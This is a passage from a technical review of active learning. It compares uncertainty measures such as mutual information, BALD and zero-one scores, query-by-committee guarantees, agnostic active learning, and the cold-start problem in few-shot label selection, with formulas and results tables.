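| Measure | (a) all 0.5 | (b) half 0, half 1 | (c) half 0.9, half 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement (many samples) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vote entropy | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
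| Variance across samples | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Average entropy of the samples | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.09 bits |

(The zeros for votes in case (a) assume that every hypothesis breaks the tie the same way. If each tossed a coin, the vote would look like a sharp disagreement.)

Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both (a) and (b). In (a) the hypotheses all give each label a probability of one half, as they might for a woman of about forty when the rule depends on youth. Her label would not help to choose between them. In (b) each hypothesis gives one label a probability of 1, but they are evenly split over which label, so learning the true one would eliminate half of them. A learner that requests labels by predictive entropy ranks these two inputs equally. Houlsby and colleagues point to earlier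 demonstrations in which such a learner kept requesting labels for noisy inputs near the boundary between classes.

In case (c) every hypothesis votes "positive", so counting votes shows complete agreement. The mutual information of 0.09 bits comes from disagreement about how likely "positive" is. Most of the uncertainty, 0.72 of 0.81 bits, would remain even if we knew which group of hypotheses was right. Whether this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Someone who only needs the more likely label can ignore it, but a doctor who treats patients only when the probability of "positive" is above 80% would treat under one group of hypotheses and not under the other.

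### The measure that chose labels best

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, make this dependence on the decision into a recipe. They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss we should expect from acting on the average prediction when we could have acted on the right hypothesis. The choice of loss then determines the measure. Logarithmic loss gives mutual information, and squared loss gives the variance, summed over the classes. Zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and nothing for a right one, gives

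$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\max_y p_m(y) - p_m(\hat y)\Big),$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that hypothesis $m$ gives class $y$, and $\hat y$ is the top class of the average prediction. A hypothesis contributes nothing if its own top class is $\hat y$. With two classes, a dissenter that gives its own label 51% contributes 0.02 before averaging, and a dissenter that is certain contributes 1. The score is therefore 0 in case (a), 0.5 in case (b) and 0 in case (c).

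They compared the three versions in active learning on six image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and four kinds of medical image. For each image, they sampled 20 hypotheses using dropout, which switches off random units of one trained network. In results averaged over three runs of 50 labelling rounds, the zero-one version needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy.

They explain that a label helps most when plausible hypotheses disagree about the top class. Suppose half the hypotheses give one image a 0.99 probability of being positive and the other half give it 0.55, while a second image gets 0.6 from one half and 0.4 from the other. Mutual information is 0.24 bits for the first image and 0.03 for the second, so BALD would select the first for labeling. The zero-one score is 0 for the first image, because both halves already classify it as positive, and 0.1 for the second,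 because they disagree about its class.

This argument isn't conclusive, because the first label could still show which group of hypotheses is right and so change the predictions for other images. Mutual information accounts for that effect, but the zero-one score does not. The zero-one score is also zero for every input on which all the top classes agree, so it can't rank those inputs. The experiments began with 100 to 1,000 labelled images and added the same number each round, which is far from a few-shot problem.

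The order changed for other tasks. Mutual information was the best of the three at detecting images from an unfamiliar dataset. With a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection and an ensemble of five networks, it scored a random CIFAR-100 image higher than a random CIFAR-10 image 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the zero-one score. Total uncertainty, which includes label noise, was the best guide for abstention.

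### Doubts about splitting uncertainty in two

Many papers call the average entropy "aleatoric" and the mutual information "epistemic". The arithmetic is correct, but researchers disagree about whether these names fit the two quantities.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare case (b) with a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. People usually take this even spread to represent complete ignorance, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, against 1 bit in case (b), where the learner has ruled out everything except 0 and 1. They argue that a measure of missing knowledge should be highest for the ignorant learner. For deciding which labels to request, though, the ordering seems right, because one label settles case (b) but gives the ignorant learner little information. Their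 other objection is harder to answer. The ignorant learner's average entropy is 0.72 bits, which looks like an estimate of label noise, but the learner has no idea where the true noise lies between 0 and 1 bit.

The two parts also fail to separate in experiments. Kirchhof and colleagues describe results in which epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human annotators as well as aleatoric scores did, and aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators did little better than chance when the labels were truly ambiguous.

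Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, though both views are common. In the face task, if every further labelled face has either all three attributes or none, the three rules remain tied even after ten thousand more labels, and the mutual information for the young man stays at 0.92 bits. Labels for a few faces with exactly two attributes would bring it to zero. Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how data is collected, and that a high score may mean a different kind of data is needed rather than more of the same kind.

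Defenders of the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty accept that what counts as reducible depends on the set-up. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes one such reply, by Sale and colleagues, and the paper's own experiment shows that the set-up includes the choice of network. Networks with one or two hidden units stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data they received. This excess uncertainty would look like label noise, but it disappeared when the researchers made the networks wider.

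Mutual information can still be useful for choosing the next label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that BALD, a popular mutual-information score, was a poor guide to how much predictive uncertainty would fall in the long run, but it tracked more closely how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. In the paper's active-learning comparisons, BALD led to better data choices than predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall.

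### What a unanimous vote is worth

All these formulas describe the hypotheses in the sample, which may not include the ones that dissent. Suppose that rules with total posterior weight $w$ would give an input a different label from the rest. A single draw misses them with probability $1-w$, so $M$ independent draws all miss them with probability

$$(1-w)^M.$$

For $w = 0.1$ and ten samples, this is 35%. It takes 29 samples to bring it below 5%.

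| Posterior weight of the dissenting rules | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 | Samples needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

If the dissenting rules have a small posterior weight $w$, it takes roughly $3/w$ samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles of neural networks usually have only five to ten members, because each takes a lot of computation to train. Agreement among all five members of an ensemble is weak evidence, because five draws would miss every dissenting rule about one time in 20 even if those rules had 45% of the posterior weight. Ten draws would miss them equally often if their weight were 26%, and 20 draws would if it were 14%.

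If each rule assigns its labels with certainty and the posterior is right, $w$ is also the probability that the unanimous label is wrong. For someone who can tolerate a 10% risk of error, 29 samples may be enough, but a 1% tolerance requires about 300. Missed disagreements also come in groups, because the same ten hypotheses usually label every photograph. If a rule is not among the ten, its disagreement is missed on every face where it would have given a different label.

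A small sample distorts the scores even when it isn't unanimous. The young man's true mutual information is 0.92 bits, but the average estimate is 0.75 from five exact draws and 0.88 from 20, because small samples tend to vary less than the posterior. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the estimate also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Five samples therefore can't give more than 2.3 bits, even with 1,000 classes.

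The second limit affects confident predictions. Suppose that four of five hypotheses give "positive" a 0% chance and the fifth gives it 10%. The predictive entropy is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 counts as label noise and 0.05 as disagreement. With two classes and five samples, that is the most disagreement possible for this total entropy. With 50 samples, 49 could give "positive" a 0% chance and one could give it 100%. The total would be the same, but all of it would count as disagreement. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing size and found that the share of uncertainty attributed to disagreement fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding ensemble members raised the share. They argue that the limit explains part, but not all, of the fall.

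### When the samples are not independent posterior draws

The calculation above assumes that the samples are independent draws from the posterior, which few practical methods provide. If the draws are independent but come from another distribution, the formula still holds, with $w$ replaced by the probability that the method produces a dissenting rule. Suppose a rule has posterior weight 1/3, but training from a random seed produces it only 2% of the time. The chance that it is missing from all ten trained networks is then 82%, compared with 1.7% for ten posterior draws. If training never produces the rule, adding more seeds will not help.

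The number of samples needed depends on whether they are independent. Ten hypotheses made by slightly perturbing two trained networks, five from each, may be little more informative than two independent draws, which would miss a rule of weight 0.1 with probability 81%. Particles that repel one another, as in Bayesian MAML, can be better than independent draws at finding rare rules, but the share of particles that predict "positive" no longer estimates the posterior probability of "positive".

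Networks trained the way TabPFN is can agree simply because each has learned the same average. Young measured this effect in an experiment where the training data carried no information about which of two contradictory hypotheses was right. The true mutual information therefore stayed at 0.53 bits, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. Young also analyses linear models with more weights than examples, where the variance among trained models depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the apparent uncertainty without any change in the data.

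Drawing more samples can't fix a sampler that leaves rules out, and proofs that an estimate improves with more samples have to assume that the sampler doesn't do this. Cho and colleagues score an input by the smallest disagreement rate between the current classifier and any hypothesis that labels that input differently, so a low score means that a small change to the classifier would flip the label. They search for such hypotheses by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. Their proof that the estimate converges, for example, assumes that the sampled hypotheses come ever closer to the relevant ones as their number grows, which they establish only for linear classifiers in two dimensions. They did find that the ranking of inputs barely changed when they sampled fewer hypotheses, which is encouraging for choosing which inputs to label, where only the ranking matters.

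## Asking for labels where the hypotheses disagree

A label eliminates hypotheses only if the remaining ones predict different answers. In the face task, the three rules disagree only on faces with exactly two of the attributes. A learner that requests labels only where the remaining rules disagree finds the right rule after 1.67 labels on average. If the eight combinations of attributes are equally common, a learner that labels random faces needs an average of 5.33, because most of its labels are for faces on which the remaining rules already agree. With more hypotheses, the difference can be much larger.

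### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a blood measurement runs from 0 to 1, patients' values are spread evenly over that range, and everyone above an unknown cut-off has a disease. Each possible cut-off is one hypothesis. If the highest negative patient so far measured 0.35 and the lowest positive one 0.60, the version space, which is the set of cut-offs that fit the labels so far, is the gap between those values. A patient at 0.20 must be negative and one at 0.80 must be positive, so only labels for patients in the gap can narrow it. Labeling a patient at 0.475, the midpoint, will halve the gap whether the label is positive or negative.

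In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) measure progress by the error of a cut-off drawn at random from the gap, which mislabels the patients who fall between it and the true cut-off. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so the expected error is a third of the gap. Requesting labels at the midpoint shrinks the gap to width $\varepsilon$ after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. With $m$ randomly chosen patients, the average gap is $2/(m+2)$, so reaching the same width takes roughly $2/\varepsilon$ labels.

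Ten labels requested at midpoints leave a gap of 1/1,024 and an expected error of 0.03%, while ten random labels leave an average gap of 1/6 and an expected error of 5.6%. After twenty labels, the expected error is 0.00003% with midpoint requests and 3.0% with random labelling. Random labelling would need 2,046 labels to match ten midpoint requests and about 2.1 million to match twenty.

In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) explain why random labelling slows down. Labelling a random patient provides information only if the patient falls in the gap, which becomes less likely as the gap shrinks. Once the gap contains only 1% of patients, about 99 in 100 random labels add no information.

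### Why fewer hypotheses need not mean fewer errors

Halving the version space also halves the error in the threshold example, but not in general. Freund and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent thresholds. Suppose the blood test has one cut-off for women and another for men, and half the patients are women. A hypothesis is now a pair of cut-offs, and the version space is a rectangle whose sides are the two gaps, $a$ and $b$. Its size is the area $ab$, but the expected error is $(a+b)/6$, which is proportional to the perimeter.

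Ten midpoint requests about women leave 1/1,024 of the original area, as do five about women and five about men. The error is still 16.7% after the first sequence, because the learner knows nothing about the men's cut-off, but it is 1.0% after the second. Every request in both sequences provided one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no label can give.

Mutual information, the quantity the BALD score is based on, has the same weakness because it does not account for how common an input is. A learner could use up its labels resolving a disagreement that affects one patient in a million.

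### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed training several hypotheses on the same data and requesting a label for an input that splits them evenly. As the committee grows, this approaches the midpoint strategy. Freund and colleagues analyse the smallest version, with two members:

1. Take the next unlabelled input from a random stream.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the posterior.
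3. If their labels for the input differ, request the true label and eliminate every hypothesis that gets it wrong. Otherwise, discard the input.
4. Stop after a sufficiently long run of inputs without a request.

If a fraction $F$ of the posterior labels an input positive, the two draws disagree with probability $2F(1-F)$. A request is therefore most likely when the posterior is evenly split, and unlikely when it is nearly unanimous. Common inputs also have more chances to trigger a request, because the inputs come from the same stream that the classifier will face. In the two-threshold example, if the women's gap were 1/1,024 and the men's gap were 1, the next request would be 1,024 times as likely to concern a man as a woman.

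To learn from fewer labels, the learner needs many unlabelled inputs. The chance that an input triggers a request equals the current error, so at an error of 0.1% the learner inspects about 1,000 inputs for each label it requests. Seung and colleagues call this a practical drawback and suggest that constructing inputs directly may be faster. But constructed inputs can be meaningless to the person labelling them. Freund and colleagues describe Baum and Lang's attempt to learn handwritten characters this way, in which many of the constructed images contained no recognizable character.

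### What the committee's guarantee requires

Freund and colleagues prove that a two-member committee can reach a low error with few labels under four conditions. The true hypothesis must come from the prior that the learner uses, the labels must contain no mistakes, and the hypothesis class must have a finite *VC dimension* $d$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and for thresholds it is 1. Finally, the expected information from each request must stay above some fixed $g > 0$ bits, whatever the earlier requests and answers were. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final error is below $\varepsilon$ and the learner has requested fewer than

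$$\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels. Here $m_0$ is a limit on the number of unlabelled inputs, which grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. The number of labels therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

The proof compares the information in all the labels with the information in the requested ones. The labels of $m$ random inputs contain at most about $d \log m$ bits in total, because most of them become predictable. The requested labels are a subset of these, but $n$ requests provide about $gn$ bits, so the wait between requests must grow exponentially. A long wait means that two random hypotheses rarely disagree. Inferring accuracy from this agreement depends on the prior. If the prior is correct, the true hypothesis is distributed like a random draw from the posterior, so the chance that two draws disagree equals the chance that one draw is wrong.

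An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, gives the information gain for the threshold problem as 0.84 bits per request. With $\delta$ at 5%, the theorem's upper limit is about 490 labels for an error of 1% and about 550 for an error of 0.1%. The increase is small because the limit grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks. Both totals are far too high, since the committee's average error in this problem falls below 1% after seven labels.

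Freund and colleagues also analyze linear separators, which classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. For a closely related problem with uniform distributions, they prove a gain of at least 0.672 bits per request in any number of dimensions. Their result for separators through the origin is weaker. It requires roughly uniform inputs and a roughly uniform prior, and labels for randomly chosen inputs must first confine the boundary's direction to a cone. Even with exactly uniform distributions, the guaranteed gain is then $0.672\,\alpha^{5d}$ bits, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the cone's half-angle and $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\alpha = 0.9$, that is 0.0035 bits, which makes the bound on the number of labels needed almost 200 times larger.

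Seung and colleagues had studied the same kind of separator with simulations and methods from statistical physics, and they too found that the error eventually falls exponentially. But while labels were few relative to the number of weights, the two-member committee did hardly better than choosing examples to label at random. A few-shot learner may never have enough labels to get past that stage.

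The prior doesn't have to be exact. If it never understates the probability of any set of hypotheses by more than a factor $\lambda$, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows by about $\lambda^2$, and the number of labels needed grows only with $\log \lambda$. But no finite $\lambda$ is large enough if the prior gave the true rule zero probability, as with the rule about earrings in the face task. The committee will then stop requesting labels once the rules it can draw agree, even though none of them is right.

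### Asking anywhere in the disagreement region

Cohn and colleagues' rule needs no prior. It requests a label whenever any two surviving hypotheses disagree about an input, even if almost all of them agree. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes the principle as never requesting a label that the learner could deduce from the information it already has. In the threshold example, the rule requests a label for every patient from the random stream who falls in the gap. The table gives the average error for each strategy.

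| Labels | Random patients | Any patient in the gap | Two-member committee | Midpoint of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.58% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.010% | 0.0012% | 0.00003% |

Cohn and colleagues' rule is somewhat inefficient because it requests labels for patients near the edges of the gap, and those labels usually rule out few hypotheses. The rule is also hard to apply exactly to complicated classifiers, because the learner must know whether any surviving hypotheses disagree, and unsampled ones may disagree even when the sampled ones all agree. A single network's confidence is no substitute because, as Cohn and colleagues point out, training tends to make a network overconfident in regions where it has seen no examples.

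How many labels the rule saves depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the surviving hypotheses get closer to the truth. The *disagreement coefficient* measures this. Let $B(h^*, r)$ be the set of hypotheses whose disagreement rate with the true hypothesis $h^*$ is at most $r$. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, defines the coefficient as

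$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{P\big[X \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big]}{r}.$$

For a threshold well inside the range, the hypotheses within $r$ of the truth are the cut-offs up to $r$ away on either side. They disagree over a region $2r$ wide, so $\theta = 2$. In the face task, any two rules disagree on a quarter of faces and the three are not unanimous on three-eighths, so $\theta = 1.5$.

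A small coefficient lets each round of labels concentrate on a small region. If every surviving hypothesis is within $r$ of the truth, the disagreement region contains at most $\theta r$ of the inputs. To halve $r$, the learner must eliminate hypotheses that are wrong on more than about $1/(2\theta)$ of that region, which takes a number of labels roughly proportional to $\theta d$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings, so the total is roughly $\theta d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, ignoring smaller factors. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) works out the coefficient for decision trees.

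The coefficient can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$, which removes the saving in labels. The lecture slides *Active Learning*, adapted from Sanjoy Dasgupta's, give an example with inputs on a circle and straight lines as classifiers. Suppose the true rule labels everything negative, and each of 100 rival lines cuts off a different 1% of the circle as positive. A negative label in one arc eliminates only one rival, so the learner needs 100 labels to eliminate them all, even though every request falls in the disagreement region. A rare disease could pose the same difficulty, since most of the labels might be used to find the first positive case.

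More unlabelled data sometimes helps. Sharma studies linear separators through the origin with $n$ features, where only the direction of an input matters. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, about $n \log^3 n \,\log(n/(\varepsilon\delta))$ labels are enough if the inputs meet two conditions. Every flat boundary through the origin must have zero probability of containing an input, and every patch of directions, or its mirror image, must have a positive probability. If either condition fails, some problems require on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Even when both hold, with three or more features, no fixed number of unlabelled inputs is enough for every distribution. The number of unlabelled inputs that Sharma's procedure uses grows exponentially with $n$, even when all directions are equally likely.

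### How one wrong label eliminates the right rule

The methods described so far discard a hypothesis as soon as it contradicts a single label. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3 and the first request is for a patient at 0.5. The patient is positive, but a technician records the label as negative. The version space becomes every cut-off above 0.5. All later requests come from that range and return "positive", so the version space shrinks towards 0.5. The final rule mislabels every patient between 0.3 and 0.5, which is 20% of all patients.

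The surviving cut-offs all give the mislabelled patients the same wrong label, so the learner never requests another label in that range and cannot detect the mistake. Twenty random labels would include about four patients from that range, and their positive labels, which the learner avoids as redundant, would expose the error. The same thing can happen with the faces. If the true rule is "young and in a hat", one wrong "negative" for the young man in the hat eliminates it. A correct label on another two-attribute face then leaves a single rule that is wrong on a quarter of all faces.

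Such mistakes needn't be rare. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten labels have a 40% chance of including at least one error. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) describes most active learners as "noise seeking" on many natural problems. These learners concentrate on inputs near the boundary between classes, where people's labels are often least reliable.

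Correct labels can cause the same trouble if no hypothesis in the class is right. For example, the disease might also occur in a few patients with very low measurements. No single cut-off would then label everyone correctly, and the label of one of those patients could eliminate the best cut-off. Balcan and colleagues point out that a hypothesis may do badly on the inputs whose labels are requested and still be the best over all inputs.

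### Tolerating errors, and what it costs

*Agnostic* active learning makes no assumption about why labels contradict the hypotheses. Its goal is an error within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$, the lowest error of any hypothesis in the class. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A², labels a random batch of inputs from the disagreement region and calculates upper and lower confidence limits for each hypothesis's error there. It discards a hypothesis only when that hypothesis's lower limit is above another's upper limit. It then drops the inputs on which all the survivors agree and repeats the process on the smaller region. The survivors may be wrong about the dropped inputs, but they all make the same errors there, so those inputs can't change which survivor is best.

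A single wrong label now shifts an error estimate slightly instead of eliminating a hypothesis, but the learner needs a whole batch of labels for each halving. Taken literally, the statistical bound that Balcan and colleagues quote requires more than 50,000 labels to confine every cut-off's error to an interval one-eighth wide with 95% confidence. Sharper bounds would require far fewer labels, but probably still more than the ten or twenty available in a few-shot problem.

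Noise also limits how many labels any such method can save. For thresholds, A² keeps the logarithmic growth when $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/16$, which for a target of 1% means the best cut-off is wrong on fewer than one patient in 1,600. When $\eta$ is above $\varepsilon$, the number of labels grows as $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower bound. If the best cut-off is wrong on 10% of patients, getting within one percentage point of it takes on the order of 100 labels, and within a tenth of a point on the order of 10,000. In the worst case, A² needs only slightly more labels than ordinary learning from random examples.

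Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, object that even with a carefully maintained version space, a modelling or computing mistake can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. Their algorithm never excludes a hypothesis. For each new input $x$, it finds the hypothesis with the lowest estimated error and the best alternative that gives $x$ the other label. If the two have similar estimated errors, it requests the label. If the alternative is clearly worse, it requests the label only with a probability that falls as the difference grows.

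Requests made this way over-represent disputed inputs. To correct for this, the algorithm gives each label a weight of $1/P$, so an input with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times if chosen. The estimated error of hypothesis $h$ after $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i}{P_i}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where $Q_i$ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true error, even for a hypothesis from a different class, so someone who later changes the type of classifier can reuse the labels. A hypothesis that loses ground because of one wrong label can also recover as later labels come in. However, a few labels with large weights can make the estimate very noisy.

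The expected number of labels for a stream of $n$ inputs is at most about $2\theta\eta n$, plus terms that grow more slowly than $n$. For thresholds, where $\theta = 2$, a best error of $\eta = 5\%$ means labelling up to about a fifth of the stream. At 25%, the bound covers the whole stream, so it no longer guarantees any saving. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in the worst case, some number of labels proportional to $\eta n$ is unavoidable.

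But the factor $\theta$ is avoidable. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) compares a new algorithm with the best possible one for the same hypothesis class and input distribution. If any algorithm can reach an error proportional to $\eta$ with $m^*$ labels, the new one needs at most about $m^* \log |H|$ labels, where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses. The paper also shows that improving on the $\log |H|$ factor is computationally intractable in general.

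More recently, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that active learning can help with every hypothesis class, even when no hypothesis is perfect. The main term in the number of labels needed is smaller than for random labelling by a factor proportional to $\eta$, and the disagreement coefficient no longer multiplies it. That term dominates only when the learner must get so close to the best hypothesis that it needs many labels anyway.

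## How well disagreement picks labels when there are very few

If the learner can sample all three rules in the face task, requesting labels only where the rules disagree takes less than a third as many labels as choosing examples at random. Real samplers miss some rules and add errors of their own, so only experiments can show whether disagreement among their samples leads to useful labels. A controlled experiment would give one model the same starting labels each time and vary only whether it chooses the next example by disagreement, by the uncertainty of its averaged prediction, or at random. Many published experiments also vary something else.

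### Two demonstrations from 2018

Finn and colleagues tested PLATIPUS on curve fitting. The target in each task was either a straight line or a sine wave over inputs from −5 to 5, with some noise in the labels. The learner began with five labelled points from a small part of that range and could request up to five more. For each request, PLATIPUS sampled several curves and chose the point where their values varied most. Over the first three requests, its error fell much further than MAML's.

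MAML fits a single curve, so it has no variance to use in choosing points, and it chose them at random. PLATIPUS and MAML therefore differed in both model and query rule, and either difference could explain the gain. Running PLATIPUS with random queries would have separated the two effects.

The starting points may also have helped. Lines fitted to a tight cluster of points fan out as they leave it, so their predictions vary most at the place farthest from the cluster. A rule that picked the farthest point without using the sampled hypotheses would have made the same first request. Distance is not always a good guide, though. Bae, Wang and Sutherland (2023), in *Exploring Active Learning in Meta-Learning*, compared several ways of choosing five points on a sine wave, all with MAML as the learner. Random choice gave a mean squared error of 24.2. Taking a central point from each of five clusters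 of inputs reduced it to 18.1, while repeatedly taking the point farthest from those already chosen raised it to 31.4. None of these rules uses sampled hypotheses, so the placement of the points can matter a great deal by itself.

Kim and colleagues tested Bayesian MAML on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each task had five classes with one labelled photograph per class (5-way 1-shot) and a pool of 20 unlabelled photographs. The learner averaged the predictions of five particles and requested the label of the photograph with the highest predictive entropy, repeating this until the pool was empty. It did better than an ensemble of separately trained MAML models, and its lead grew as it acquired more labels.

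Predictive entropy doesn't separate disagreement from ambiguity. Kim and colleagues take the growing lead as a sign that the chosen photographs were informative, but this seems doubtful. Once the pool is empty, each learner has all 25 labels, so their order no longer matters. If the lead is still growing then, it must come largely from how the two models learn.

Accuracy also fell over the first few requests. Kim and colleagues suggest that the learner had unbalanced its classes by choosing photographs without regard to class. After one request, for example, one class has two labelled photographs and the other four have one each, and a model adapted to that set may predict the larger class too often.

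### The cold-start problem

Query rules that work well with thousands of labels often do no better than random choice with a handful. Researchers call this the cold-start problem and usually attribute it to the poor uncertainty estimates of networks trained on very few examples. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) tested seven established rules, including BALD, which scores images by the disagreement among sampled hypotheses. The tests used image collections with 10 to 200 classes and added one to ten labels per class in each round. Networks trained on the images chosen by any of the seven rules did about as well as networks trained on randomly chosen images, or worse.

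Their own method, TypiClust, ignores predictions altogether:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images so that it gives similar images similar numerical features.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labels.
3. Take the largest clusters that have no label yet, and request the most typical image in each. The most typical image is the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

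TypiClust beat random selection by a wide margin. In one test, a classifier that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The method needs both clustering and typicality. Picking a random image from each cluster did much worse, and so did picking typical images without clustering, which tends to select near-copies of the same picture.

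Poor uncertainty estimates do not seem to be the whole problem. Hacohen and colleagues trained an "oracle" network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its uncertainty to choose images for a second network that started with ten labels. The images the oracle was most uncertain about were even worse choices than those picked by the ordinary uncertainty rules.

This result is evidence against labelling difficult images early, but it is only weak evidence about disagreement. The oracle has already learned the task, so it is uncertain only about images that remain hard once the rule is known. In the face task, an oracle that had learned the rule "young and in a hat" would be certain about the young man in a hat with his mouth shut, so it would never select him for labelling. But his label would be very useful to a learner that has only narrowed the rule to three candidates.

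Hacohen and colleagues also offer a model of why easy examples should come first. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. The learner masters each kind separately, and the hard kind takes ten times as many labels to reach the same error. In their example, the expected error after $m$ randomly chosen labels is

$$0.8\,e^{-0.8m} + 0.2\,e^{-0.02m}.$$

One more easy label reduces the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$, and one more hard label at a rate of $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$. The easy label reduces the error 40 times as much at the start, but after about 4.7 labels the hard label reduces it more. Hacohen and colleagues prove that this kind of switch happens for a broad family of error curves, though when it happens depends on the task.

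In this model, a label for a hard case becomes the better choice once the learner can handle the easy ones. The learner in the face task can handle them from the start, because earlier tasks have taught it what a typical positive or negative looks like, and it has only the disputed faces left to learn from. A network trained from scratch on ten photographs lacks this knowledge, so meta-learning should shorten the cold start.

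### Choosing examples for a meta-learner

Bae and colleagues tested several query rules on learners already trained on other tasks or classes. Each new task had five classes, and the learner could request either five or 25 labels in total. Besides random choice and TypiClust, they tested choosing the images with the highest entropy or the smallest margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. Their own rule fits one Gaussian cluster per available label to the learner's features and requests the image nearest the centre of each cluster. The table gives accuracy in percent.

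| Learner and images | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | TypiClust | Gaussian clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, FC100 | 5 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 30.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoNet, FC100 | 25 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| MAML, miniImageNet | 5 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 37.7 |
| MAML, miniImageNet | 25 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Baseline++, birds | 5 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 50.5 | 29.8 | 59.6 |
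| Baseline++, birds | 25 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 82.7 |

(ProtoNet assigns an image to the class whose average features are nearest. Baseline++ trains an ordinary classifier on other classes and then fits a new final layer.)

Entropy and margin did worse than random choice in all 12 comparisons, even when the classifier had been trained on earlier tasks. The Gaussian rule came first in every row, but in a further test on birds, with five labels and a network trained on general photographs, it reached 59.9%, while a competing rule that tries to cover the feature space reached 62.1%. TypiClust did poorly on birds, so clustering isn't automatically safe either. Bae and colleagues found that TypiClust tends to choose images in dense areas but far from the cluster centres.

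These results don't rule out disagreement as a way to choose labels. Entropy and margin both came from a single model's prediction, and no rule in the comparison used several sampled hypotheses. The learner also chose all its images at once, before seeing any new labels, so the most uncertain ones could easily have been near-duplicates. But Bae and colleagues found broadly similar results when they retrained the model more often between requests.

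### BALD against entropy and chance on text

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *PromptAL*, come closer to isolating the effect of disagreement. They trained the language model RoBERTa to classify texts, starting with 32 labelled examples and adding 32 in each of ten rounds, for 352 in total. Their baselines included BALD, predictive entropy, random choice, and a rule that groups the texts into clusters and picks the central ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten rounds and five runs.

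| Dataset (classes) | Random | Entropy | BALD | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4) | 84.7 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| DBpedia (14) | 91.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 93.7 |
| IMDB (2) | 85.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 86.3 |
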